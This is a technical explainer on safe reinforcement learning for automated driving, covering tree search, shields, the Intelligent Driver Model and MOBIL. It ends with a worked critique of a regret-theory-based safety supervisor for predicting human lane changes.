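# Safe reinforcement learning for driving with tree search, shields and models of human drivers

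## Learned driving policies, tree search, shields and driver models

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It appeals to engineers of automated vehicles because nobody can write a rule for every traffic situation. But an error on the road can kill someone, so safe reinforcement learning for driving supplements the learned policy with a search through possible futures, a check that can veto an action, or a proof that certain actions cannot end in a collision. Nearly all of these additions rely on a model of how human drivers behave.

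A traffic scene can introduce learned policies, tree search, shields and driver models. An automated car (the ego vehicle) is driving at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, in the right-hand lane of a motorway. A car 30 m ahead is driving at 15 m/s. A third car is 40 m behind in the left lane, driving at 25 m/s. The ego vehicle can follow the slow car, brake, or pull out and overtake. Nothing is urgent yet. The time-to-collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, is 6 s for the car in front and would be 8 s for the car behind if the ego vehicle changed lanes now.

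### States, actions and values

Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). In the overtaking scene, the state holds the positions, speeds and lanes of the three cars. The transition function accounts for what might happen next, including whether the driver behind slows down. The reward might be 1 for each time step at the desired speed, minus a small penalty for each lane change. A policy maps each state to an action.

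The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, accept this for the motion of the ego vehicle but doubt it for everyone else on the road. Their doubt is reasonable. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, cite observations that people drive differently after sitting in congestion for a while, and a snapshot of positions and speeds does not record that congestion. One remedy is to add the missing facts to the state as hidden variables and estimate them from how each car moves, which makes the model a partially observable MDP. Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making*, do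 this for how timid or aggressive the surrounding drivers are.

A good policy maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Hoel and colleagues use γ = 0.95 and steps of 0.75 s, so a reward 15 s away counts for about 36% of its face value. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

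$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In words, the value of pulling out now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over everything the other drivers might do. Knowing Q* would solve the problem, since the best policy picks the action with the highest value.

Q-learning estimates these values without knowing the transition function. The program acts, records the reward and the next state, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards the right-hand side of the equation. If the estimate for pulling out is 8.0, the move earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 9.0, then the target is 1 + 0.95 × 9.0 = 9.55, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 8.155. Traffic has far too many states for a table of values, so deep Q-learning replaces the table with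 a neural network. To discover anything new, the program must also try actions that look inferior. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, which picks a random action with a small probability ε.

### Why a penalty for crashes does not prevent them

The natural way to make a learned driving policy careful is to penalize collisions. This cannot prevent collisions during training, because the policy learns from the penalty only by colliding, and random exploration will cause it to collide. These collisions are harmless in a simulator. A more serious problem is that the finished policy can still crash, because it is trained to maximize average reward, which can be high despite occasional crashes.

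Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work this out for an overtaking manoeuvre. Let ordinary attempts earn between −1 and 1, let a crash earn −r, and let p be the probability of a crash. Crashes then lower the average reward by p × r. If r = 100 and a policy crashes once in 10,000 attempts, crashes lower its average reward by 0.01. If the policy also completes two more overtakes per hundred attempts than a more cautious one, at a reward of 1 each, it gains 0.02 per attempt, so training favours it. To hold the crash probability down to p, the designer needs a penalty much larger than 1/p. For a probability of one in a billion, the penalty must be far above a billion, while ordinary rewards are around 1.

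A penalty of that size wrecks the learning. The variance of the return grows as p × r², so with p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰ the standard deviation exceeds 300,000, and the useful differences between policies, a few hundredths, are too small to detect. The program also needs 1/p attempts on average to encounter one crash. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes a related point about the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. Almost all of the gradient comes from rare near-misses and crashes, so the estimate varies widely depending on which few occur in the sample. The paper proposes estimating the gradient from these critical events alone, which removes the noise from ordinary driving without changing the estimate's expected value. This method still requires obtaining enough critical events.

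Bouton and colleagues tested collision penalties in simulation. Their car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, past another car and a pedestrian, choosing among four accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s². They trained policies with a reward of 1 for getting across and collision penalties between 1 and 5, then measured performance over 10,000 runs. The learned policy collided in 0.96% of runs with both the car and the pedestrian, 0.63% with the pedestrian alone and 0.2% with the car alone. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that still crossed in tolerable time. With a penalty of 5, the car avoided collisions by staying where it was.

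Bouton and colleagues then removed dangerous actions from the car's options, both during and after training. No collision occurred in 10,000 runs of any of the three scenarios. With both road users present, the constrained car needed 28 time steps on average, compared with 22 for the unconstrained car. With only the pedestrian present, the constrained car was faster, at 17 time steps compared with 23. The researchers required a 0.9999 probability of getting across without a collision. Ten thousand runs without a collision are too few to confirm that figure, since at 95% confidence they exclude only collision rates above about 3 in 10,000. The researchers acknowledge that more simulations might turn up a collision.

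Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already concluded that hard limits belong outside the learning. In their design, a network learns to choose a target speed, a position in the lane and, for each nearby car, whether to give way, go first or keep clear. They call these choices desires. A conventional, non-learning trajectory planner then looks for the path that best fits the desires among those that stay on the road and away from the predicted positions of other cars. They showed the design on a stretch of road where traffic merges from both sides. They call this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because the software and data were proprietary.

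### Monte Carlo tree search

A trained policy takes a state and immediately returns an action. A planner can instead use the time before the next decision to simulate what might happen. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does this with a generative model, a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns one possible next state. MCTS builds a tree from the current state, with states as nodes and actions as branches.

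In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) divide each iteration of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) into four steps. *Selection* follows a path from the root down through the existing tree, using a rule that balances promising actions against rarely tried ones. *Expansion* adds a new state at the end of that path. *Evaluation* estimates the return from the new state, either with a learned value function or with a rollout, which simulates the scene forward under a simple fixed policy and adds up the rewards. *Backup* uses this estimate to update the average return of every action on the path and adds one to each action's visit count. In the plain MCTS that Hoel and colleagues use for comparison, a rollout lasts 20 steps, or 15 s of traffic, and after 2,000 iterations the ego vehicle takes the most visited action at the root.

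The usual selection rule picks the action with the largest upper confidence bound:

$$UCB(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the average return so far, N(s) the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c a constant that sets how much exploration to do. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials. Suppose that 100 iterations have passed through the root of the overtaking scene, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5:

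| Action | Visits | Average return | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 60 | 0.70 | 0.139 | 0.839 |
| Overtake | 30 | 0.66 | 0.196 | 0.856 |
| Brake | 10 | 0.50 | 0.339 | 0.839 |

The search simulates overtaking next, although following has the better average. With c = 0.1, the exploration bonuses would be a fifth as large, and the search would simulate following instead.

If that simulation ends in a collision with a return of 0, backup lowers the average for overtaking from 0.66 to 0.639, and the next iteration selects braking by a margin of 0.001. One crash in 31 tries has therefore lowered the action's value by about 0.02. MCTS averages over collisions just as Q-learning does, so an action that scores well enough otherwise can still be selected after a few of them. To avoid relying on the average for safety, Hoel and colleagues remove the actions that lead to collisions at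 every time step.

Traffic also differs from board games because positions and speeds are continuous. The simulator almost never returns the same next state twice, so the tree would be very wide and only one layer deep. To prevent this, progressive widening limits the number of next states under an action to kN^α after N visits. With the values in Hoel and colleagues, k = 1 and α = 0.3, an action visited 2,000 times has only about ten next states. If the driver behind reacts badly one time in a hundred, the first layer of the tree will lack that reaction in roughly nine searches out of ten.

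### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the learned policy alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea from the formal verification of software into reinforcement learning and describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield comes before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, which in the overtaking scene, with the left lane occupied, might be "follow" and "brake". A post-posed shield comes after the policy and replaces any unsafe action it chooses. If the policy picks "overtake" in the same scene, the shield sends "brake" to the vehicle instead.

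A post-posed shield corrects an action after the program has chosen it, so training needs a rule for what reward to assign to the chosen action that was never carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The program can assign a punishment, and so learn that pulling out in that situation is bad without ever having done it. Or it can assign the reward that the replacement action earned, but then it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. However, a post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that was never designed for one.

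Both kinds of shield must look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so a shield that reacts only at the edge acts too late. It has to keep the car out of every state from which the car can no longer stop in time. Designers compute such a shield from a formal model of the surroundings, and the guarantee no longer holds when real traffic does something the model excludes.

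In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) call the two forms of shield pre-shields and post-shields. They define the risk of an action as the probability that it eventually leads to a violation, even if the best possible actions follow it. The pre-shield admits every action whose risk is below a chosen threshold, or the least risky actions if none qualifies. For the post-shield, the user chooses the replacement action, such as braking or the safe action with the highest Q value. They also report that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning despite the theory behind it, which they attribute to missing software and the work of writing the formal model. Their Python library provides the software, but users still have to write the model.

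Many driving systems use something weaker than a formal model. Some use a safety supervisor, which in this report means a shield that predicts the traffic a few seconds ahead and vetoes an action if the predicted outcome is unsafe, but offers no proof of safety. Others have a backup policy, a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a stop, and allow an action only if that manoeuvre will still be available afterwards.

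### Formulas for following and changing lanes

All these methods need some account of what the other cars will do. The commonest one for following a vehicle is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a driver's acceleration from the speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the closing speed Δv:

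$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first part of the bracket describes an empty road, where acceleration falls from its maximum a at standstill to zero at the desired speed v₀. The last term produces braking, based on a comparison of the actual gap with a desired gap s*. The desired gap consists of a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an allowance for closing speed that also depends on the driver's comfortable deceleration b. The exponent 4 is a choice. Treiber and colleagues found the most realistic behaviour between an exponent of 1, where acceleration tails off early, and a very large one, where it stays constant up to the desired speed.

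For the ego vehicle in the overtaking scene, v = 20, Δv = 5 and s = 30. Hoel and colleagues list parameters for a "normal" driver: v₀ = 25 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1.4 m/s² and b = 2.0 m/s². The desired gap is 2 + 30 + 100/3.35 = 61.9 m, about twice what is there. The free-road part is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, the braking term is (61.9/30)² = 4.25, and 1.4 × (0.59 − 4.25) gives a braking of about 5.1 m/s². That is hard braking, two and a half times the "comfortable" figure. The result depends heavily on who is driving, as the other two types in Hoel and colleagues show when put into the same scene:

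| | Normal | Timid | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 25.0 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Time gap (s) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Minimum distance (m) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable deceleration (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Desired gap in this scene (m) | 61.9 | 99.9 | 40.4 |
| Braking in this scene (m/s²) | 5.1 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

The simulation caps braking at 8 m/s², so the timid driver would hit that limit. If the slow car holds its speed, braking at a constant 0.42 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. The formula produces much harder braking because it restores a preferred distance, whether or not a collision threatens.

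That caution is deliberate. When a driver approaches a stationary obstacle, the IDM brakes more gently than necessary while there is room and more sharply than necessary once there is not. With b = 2 m/s², it brakes at about 0.5 m/s² where a constant 1 m/s² would be enough, and at 8 m/s² where 4 m/s² would be enough. Treiber and colleagues credit this behaviour with making the model free of collisions. That is useful for studying traffic jams but a limitation for studying safety, because the IDM does not represent distracted drivers, such as those looking at a phone. Kesting and colleagues, two of whom are among the model's inventors, concede that traffic models of this kind assume rational drivers who avoid collisions, and that any crashes in the simulation have no explanatory or predictive power.

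MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", is the companion rule for changing lanes. It has no separate theory of why people change lanes and reuses the accelerations from the car-following formula. Its safety criterion allows a change only if the new follower, the next car behind in the target lane, would not have to brake harder than a limit b_safe. The incentive criterion then asks whether the change is worth it:

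$$\tilde a_e - a_e + p\left[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\right] > a_{th}$$

The subscripts stand for the car that would change lanes (e), its new follower (n) and its old follower (o). A tilde marks the acceleration after the change, and a_th is a small threshold that discourages pointless lane changes. The politeness factor p sets how much weight the driver gives to the followers, and at p = 0 the driver ignores them. As *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) points out, the incentive criterion also protects the car changing lanes, because moving into a tight gap would force it to brake hard.

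In the scene, if the left lane is free ahead, pulling out would change the ego vehicle's acceleration from -5.1 to 0.8 m/s², a gain of 6.0. MOBIL still forbids the move if a normal driver is 40 m behind at 25 m/s, because by the IDM that driver would have to brake at 5.2 m/s², and the limit is 2.0. The gap would have to be about 64 m. At 70 m, the follower brakes at 1.7 m/s², politeness (0.05 for a normal driver) takes less than 0.1 off the gain, and the ego vehicle changes lanes. Hoel and colleagues reduced the politeness factor on purpose, so that slow drivers would not always move aside and the task would be harder.

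### Three uses of a driver model

Hoel and colleagues use the IDM and MOBIL as the generative model in their tree search, to predict what other drivers will do. The same two formulas also control the other cars in the simulator that tests the planner. This is common and convenient, but it makes the planner look better than it is, because the planner has to estimate the other drivers' parameters but never encounters a driver who departs from the formulas.

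A driver model can also serve as a pattern for the ego vehicle to imitate. Tomov and colleagues trained a scoring network on 1,360 hours of expert human driving to pick the most human-like of several candidate trajectories. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that people do not behave identically each time they face the same situation, so imitation is never exact, and small errors can accumulate into large ones.

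Finally, a driver model can *set the standard of safety*. This reference driver represents a competent human who reacts within a stated time and brakes with a stated force. The automated vehicle passes the test if it avoids every collision that this driver would have avoided.

One driver model seldom suits all of these purposes. A model used for prediction must cover the full range of human behaviour, including the inattentive and rude driving that a vehicle should not copy. A model used as a standard must be fixed and open to inspection, even if that makes it less realistic. Evidence that a model works well for one purpose is therefore only weak evidence that it works for another. The IDM reproduces traffic jams well, but that doesn't show that it can predict how a startled driver behaves half a second before an impact.

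### Two meanings of regret

"Regret" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In decision theory, anticipated regret is the pain a person expects to feel if another option turns out to have been better. A driver stuck behind a slow car may pull out partly because they expect to regret staying there if the left lane remains empty, while the thought of forcing somebody to brake hard discourages them. On this view, anticipated regret influences the choice before anything has happened, so it could be included in a driver model.

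In learning theory, regret is the reward an algorithm loses compared with the best available choice. If overtaking is worth 0.8 on average and following is worth 0.7, an algorithm that follows ten times has a regret of 1.0. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the term in this sense when they mention "vanishing regret" algorithms for games with several players, where the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Low regret does not mean that the vehicle avoided collisions.

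## A safety supervisor that predicts lane changes from drivers' anticipated regret

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982, and David Bell published much the same idea that year. All three were responding to the failures of expected utility theory, in which a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Real people often choose differently. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell suggests that a sum of money doesn't fully describe an outcome, because a person who finds out that another option would have paid better also feels a loss. Giving up a little money to avoid that feeling may therefore be sensible, although departures from the theory had usually been explained by the mental effort that perfect consistency takes.

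In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to motor traffic. They built a safety supervisor that uses a human driver's anticipated regret to predict whether the driver is about to pull out in front of the ego vehicle. The supervisor prevented every collision in their simulation. This result doesn't show how much regret theory contributed, but the published parameters are complete enough to check.

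### How regret changes a choice

Regret theory compares two options event by event. Suppose that one option has value xᵢ if event i happens, that the other has value yᵢ, and that the event has probability pᵢ. The person chooses the first option if

$$\sum_i p_i\,Q(x_i-y_i) > 0$$

Q converts a difference in value into a strength of feeling. It is an odd function, so doing worse by some amount hurts exactly as much as doing better by that amount pleases. If Q is linear, the formula reduces to expected utility. With regret, Q gets steeper as the difference grows, so a difference of 20 counts more than twice as much as a difference of 10.

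Take a commuter with three routes home and three equally likely traffic conditions. The table gives the journey times in minutes.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Route B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Route C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Every route takes 10, 20 or 30 minutes with equal probability, so expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer any of them. Compared with B, route A saves ten minutes in two conditions and loses twenty in the third. In regret theory, the large loss outweighs the two small savings, so the commuter takes B. By the same reasoning, the commuter prefers C to B and A to C, so the preferences form a cycle. Most theories of rational choice rule out such cycles, but Loomes and Sugden accepted them and called their proposal an alternative theory of rational choice.

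Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also departs from expected utility. It compares each outcome with a reference point, such as the person's present wealth, and gives losses more weight than gains. Some people, for example, need a gain of $2,000 to make up for a loss of $1,000. It also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. But it values each option on its own, so like expected utility it gives the commuter no reason to choose between the routes. In prospect theory, a driver behind a slow lorry minds going slower than the speed they regard as normal, whereas in regret theory they mind going slower than they would have in the other lane.

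In *Optimization of Lane-Changing Decision Model for Enhancing Human Factors*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2023) use prospect theory to model optional lane changes. They object that most models of individual vehicles assume rational drivers. Before building their model, they used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, to find out which factors matter in a lane change.

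### Evidence for and against regret

Experiments give better evidence that people are averse to regret than that regret theory is correct. *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017) found that most subjects were averse to regret, but their attitudes to risk differed from what the theory predicts. The way experimenters present choices can also produce results that look like regret, because people give an event more weight when a table splits it into two columns. Experiments designed to avoid this effect have still mostly agreed with regret theory, apart from some deviations that rules of thumb and reference points can explain.

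Evidence from driving is more limited. Sigal Kaplan and Carlo Prato's *The application of the random regret minimization model to drivers' choice* (2012) lists earlier surveys in which people who expected to regret speeding were less inclined to speed. These surveys mostly measured intentions. Results were mixed for risks to oneself. Anticipated regret made no significant difference to seat-belt use in Turkey, but young Australians who anticipated more regret had weaker intentions to walk while drunk.

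Kaplan and Prato used American crash records from 2005 to 2009 to study what drivers did in the last moments before a crash. They sorted the drivers' reactions into no manoeuvre, braking, steering, braking and steering together, and others such as accelerating. Then they fitted two models to the records, one in which drivers minimize anticipated regret and one in which they maximize utility. The regret model fitted slightly better, with an adjusted R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) of 0.492 against 0.491. The log-likelihoods imply that both models gave the manoeuvre the driver chose an average probability of 44.2%. The sample is so large that the difference in fit is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to be of much use for prediction, and the records contain only drivers who crashed.

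The result shows that a model that includes regret can predict well for reasons unrelated to regret, though it doesn't refute regret theory. Anyone who builds a supervisor on such a model has to check which part of the model accounts for its accuracy.

### A lane change as a choice between two options

Chen and colleagues study a situation where a human driver's behaviour is hard to predict. The driver is in a slow lane, blocked by a car travelling at speed v_s, and would like to drive at v_b. The ego vehicle is approaching from behind in the other lane at a faster speed, v_f, and has to predict whether the driver will pull out in front of it. It can measure the speeds and the gap, but not v_b. Chen and colleagues argue that the speed limit or the speed of the faster lane is usually a reasonable estimate of v_b.

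The driver can change lanes or keep to the lane, and the gap is either large enough or too small:

| | Gap large enough | Gap too small |
|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | no cost | collision |
| Keep lane | delay | no cost |

The value in the last cell is a modelling choice. A driver who stays in the lane is delayed in both columns. But Chen and colleagues reason that if pulling out would have led to a collision, the driver missed nothing by staying, so they assign no cost to the delay. *Respect Your Emotion* (2019), a regret model for teams of humans and robots, more conventionally enters the cost of its sure option in both columns.

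To turn the table into a prediction, Chen and colleagues need a value for the threat of a collision, a value for the delay, and a probability. They assume that the threat grows with the kinetic energy of the approaching vehicle, and so with v_f². This is a guess about how drivers perceive the threat. The damage in a real rear-end collision depends mainly on the difference between the two speeds. They measure the delay as the time lost over some stretch of road that the driver has in mind. A stretch that takes 10 s at 12.5 m/s takes 22.5 s at 5.56 m/s, a loss of 12.5 s.

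Only the ratio of the two costs matters, because people judge a cost against the worst that could happen. Chen and colleagues call this the range effect. They set the cost of a collision to 1, which makes the relative cost of delay

$$D = \frac{\eta}{v_f^{2}}\left(\frac{v_b}{v_s}-1\right)$$

The constant η combines how far ahead a driver thinks with how threatening they find other vehicles, and it varies between drivers.

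A driver judges the probability of a successful lane change by comparing t_c, the time-to-collision with the approaching vehicle, with τ_s, the duration they have in mind for a comfortable lane change. If t_c is longer than τ_s, the driver regards success as certain. Otherwise, they estimate its probability as p = t_c/τ_s. With τ_s = 4 s, for instance, a time-to-collision of 3 s means a 75% chance of success.

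Two curves then distort these quantities. Probability weighting replaces p with

$$w(p)=\exp\left(-\beta_1(-\ln p)^{\beta_2}\right)$$

and regret replaces a difference in cost, Δ, with

$$q(\Delta)=\sigma_1\sinh(\sigma_2\Delta)+\sigma_3\Delta$$

The second term of q is a straight line and stands for the "rational" comparison of costs. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is nearly straight close to zero and then climbs faster and faster, so this term carries the regret. It plays the part of the bend in Q that sent the commuter round in a circle. Since q is odd, the decision value is

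$$e = w(p)\,q(D) - \left(1-w(p)\right)q(1)$$

The model predicts a lane change if e is positive. The regret on the left is for having stayed behind a slow car when there was room to overtake, and the regret on the right is for having pulled out when there wasn't room.

### One driver's parameters

The formula has seven constants that depend on the driver. Chen and colleagues put one person in a driving simulator based on CARLA, an open-source program for testing automated vehicles, and varied the speeds and gaps of the surrounding traffic. They recorded whether the person changed lanes and fitted the constants to those decisions by logistic regression. The fitted model reproduced 83.33% of the decisions.

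This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model with seven adjustable constants can closely fit one person's choices, and Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy on the same data they used for fitting. They don't report how many decisions there were or how often the person changed lanes. If the person kept to the lane four times out of five, a rule that always predicts "keep" would score 80%. Chen and colleagues call the experiment a pilot study and planned to test more people.

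The fitted values were σ₁ = 10.18, σ₂ = 0.113, σ₃ = 0.511, η = 152.6 m²/s², β₁ = 9.92, β₂ = 2.38 and τ_s = 3.52 s. Chen and colleagues don't work an example with these values, so the calculations below are not from their paper. The calculations apply the decision formula to the speeds in the later experiment. The driver and the blocking car both travel at 5.56 m/s (20 km/h), and the desired speed and the approaching vehicle's speed are both 12.5 m/s (45 km/h).

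The relative cost of delay is then D = (152.6/156.25) × (12.5/5.56 − 1) = 1.22. Since a collision has a cost of 1, the formula implies that this driver would rather be hit from behind than stay behind the slow car, which is implausible for a real person. The constants make sense only in combination, and any caution the driver shows must come from another part of the formula.

The regret curve gives q(1.22) = 2.03 and q(1) = 1.66. The decision value changes sign where w(p) = 1.66/(2.03 + 1.66) = 0.45, which corresponds to p = 0.71 and a time-to-collision of 0.71 × 3.52 = 2.5 s. The approaching vehicle is closing at 6.94 m/s, so the model predicts that the driver switches from keeping the lane to changing lanes at a gap of about 17 m.

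| Gap (m) | Time-to-collision (s) | Estimated chance of success, p | Weighted chance, w(p) | Decision value, e | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.73 | 0.49 | 0.01 | −1.62 | Keep |
| 15 | 2.16 | 0.61 | 0.17 | −1.05 | Keep |
| 17 | 2.45 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.14 | Keep |
| 18 | 2.59 | 0.74 | 0.56 | +0.39 | Change |
| 20 | 2.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 | +1.32 | Change |

Regret has little effect on the switching gap. Removing the sinh term and leaving everything else unchanged moves the gap by about a millimetre. This is because σ₂ is small enough to keep sinh nearly linear over this range, so q(1.22) is almost exactly 1.22 times q(1). The effect is slightly larger when the delay is extreme. If the blocking car and the driver behind it are both travelling at 1 m/s, removing the term moves the switch from 1.98 s to 2.01 s.

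Probability weighting has a much larger effect, since setting w(p) = p reduces the switching gap from 17 m to 11 m. The fitted curve converts a 50% chance of success to less than 2% and a 90% chance to 95%. This driver therefore overweights moderate risks of a collision and underweights small ones, whereas prospect theory usually assumes the opposite. The curve is also so steep that the formula is almost a fixed rule, under which the driver pulls out if the approaching vehicle is more than about two and a half seconds away.

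Even the probability weighting may not reflect how this driver thinks. Without it, raising τ_s from 3.5 s to 5.5 s would put the switch in this scene at the same 17 m. It is hard to tell from one driver's decisions whether the driver distorts probabilities or thinks a lane change needs more time. The table of costs does retain part of regret theory, because it assigns no cost to a delay if pulling out would have failed. If Chen and colleagues had included the delay cost in both columns, the model with these constants would predict that the driver always pulls out. But the sinh curve, which they introduce to represent regret, has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

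In the same scene, MOBIL's safety rule with the previous section's "normal" driver would require about 30 m rather than 17 m, because at 17 m the Intelligent Driver Model would have the approaching vehicle brake at almost 9 m/s². Steady braking at 1.4 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision, though, if the driver who pulls out holds their speed. Two reasonable driver models can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two on the distance at which a human will pull out, so a supervisor's predictions depend on which model its designer picks.

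If the prediction reduces to a threshold, researchers could also measure that threshold directly. In *Human-Like Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) used trials on a real highway to look for a two-level threshold that matches drivers' own sense of whether they can safely change lanes ahead of a fast-approaching car.

### How the supervisor works

Chen and colleagues use double deep Q-learning, a version of deep Q-learning in which one network picks the best next action and a slowly updated copy estimates its value. This reduces Q-learning's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. The network has twelve inputs. Eight are the distances and relative speeds of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes, and the other four are the ego vehicle's speed, lateral position, steering angle and throttle. The vehicle can move left or right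 at 1.8 m/s, or speed up or slow down at 2 m/s². The reward favours a steady 12.5 m/s, the centre of the lane and a safe distance, with weights between 3 and 15, while a collision has a weight of 2,000.

The supervisor checks each action before the ego vehicle carries it out. It uses the regret model to predict whether the human driver will change lanes, then projects both vehicles' positions 0.7 s ahead in steps of 0.1 s. If the distance between them falls below 18 m at any step, the supervisor treats the action as unsafe. Chen and colleagues don't state whether this limit applies to vehicles in different lanes, but presumably it doesn't, because their test begins with the two vehicles 10 m apart.

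The supervisor replaces an unsafe lane change with staying in the lane, and an unsafe acceleration with braking. If an action would take the ego vehicle off the road, the supervisor substitutes a default such as keeping to the lane. The rules don't cover the case where holding the present speed is unsafe, and the algorithm doesn't check the replacement action before sending it on. A formally proved shield would have to guarantee that a safe action is always available.

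The supervisor is a post-posed shield, as defined in the previous section, and Chen and colleagues penalize the actions it rejects. The program stores each rejected action in memory with the collision penalty and no next state, as though the crash had happened. It also stores the replacement action with the reward it earned, and later trains the network on random samples from this memory. The drawback is that the program treats every veto as correct, so if the supervisor vetoes a harmless action, the network learns that this action ends in a crash.

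The look-ahead is only 0.7 s, in which the ego vehicle moves 1.26 m sideways, a fraction of a lane. From 12.5 m/s, braking at 2 m/s², it needs about 3.5 s and 12 m of closing distance to match the speed of a car travelling at 5.56 m/s. The 18 m threshold compensates for the short look-ahead by making the ego vehicle brake while it still has room. But the threshold protects it only if the regret model predicts that the other driver will pull out. At 12.5 m/s, the model predicts this for gaps above 17 m. For smaller gaps it predicts that the driver will stay, so the supervisor detects no conflict and doesn't intervene, even though a driver who misjudges the gap and pulls out at 10 m is more dangerous.

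### What the simulation found

Chen and colleagues tested the supervisor on a straight, 400 m two-lane road in CARLA. A slow car blocked one lane at 5.56 m/s. A second car followed it at the same speed, but its simulated driver wanted to reach 12.5 m/s. The ego vehicle was 10 m away from the second car. They trained one program with the supervisor and one without, each for 1,500 epochs, where an epoch is a single drive that ends with a collision or at the end of the road.

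No epochs ended in a collision with the supervisor, compared with 129 (8.6%) without it. The supervised program also learned faster over the first 200 epochs because no crashes cut its drives short. Both programs reached about the same reward by the 800th epoch, so the supervisor didn't make the final policy worse, at least in this scene.

The collision figures for the unsupervised program are inconsistent. Earlier in the paper, Chen and colleagues state that about 14.5% of training epochs ended in a collision, and that 3.46% of trials still did after the policy had converged. They don't explain why these figures differ from 8.6%. Their parameter table also lists 1,200 epochs where the text has 1,500, and only 1,500 fits both the 129 collisions and the 8.6% rate. None of this affects the zero collisions with the supervisor, but it leaves the size of the improvement uncertain. Random actions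 may have caused some of the late collisions, because the program was still choosing 5% of its actions at random at the end of training.

### The claim of guaranteed safety

The experiment can't support Chen and colleagues' conclusions that safety "is guaranteed during training" and that the supervisor ensures a trained policy without collisions.

The main reason is that the simulated drivers obeyed the regret model. Chen and colleagues used the same formula, with the same fitted constants, to move the other cars and to predict them, so the supervisor's predictions of the other drivers' decisions were always right. For the one real driver, the formula got one decision in six wrong, even though it had been fitted to that driver's data. Hoel and colleagues also tested their planner only with drivers that followed its own formulas, but the planner had to infer what kind of driver each one was.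 Chen and colleagues made all their simulated drivers identical and left telling different drivers apart to future work.

At any speed up to the ego vehicle's target of 12.5 m/s, the simulated driver never pulled out without leaving it enough room to slow down. At the starting gap of 10 m, the fitted driver pulls out only if the ego vehicle is travelling below about 9.8 m/s, and from that speed the ego vehicle needs less than 5 m to slow down. At 12.5 m/s, the driver waits for a gap of 17 m, and the ego vehicle needs 12 m. The 1,500 epochs included no driver who pulled out at 10 m when the ego vehicle was travelling at 12.5 m/s. If a real driver did that and stayed at 5.56 m/s, the ego vehicle would hit them at nearly 3 m/s, even braking as hard as the program allows.

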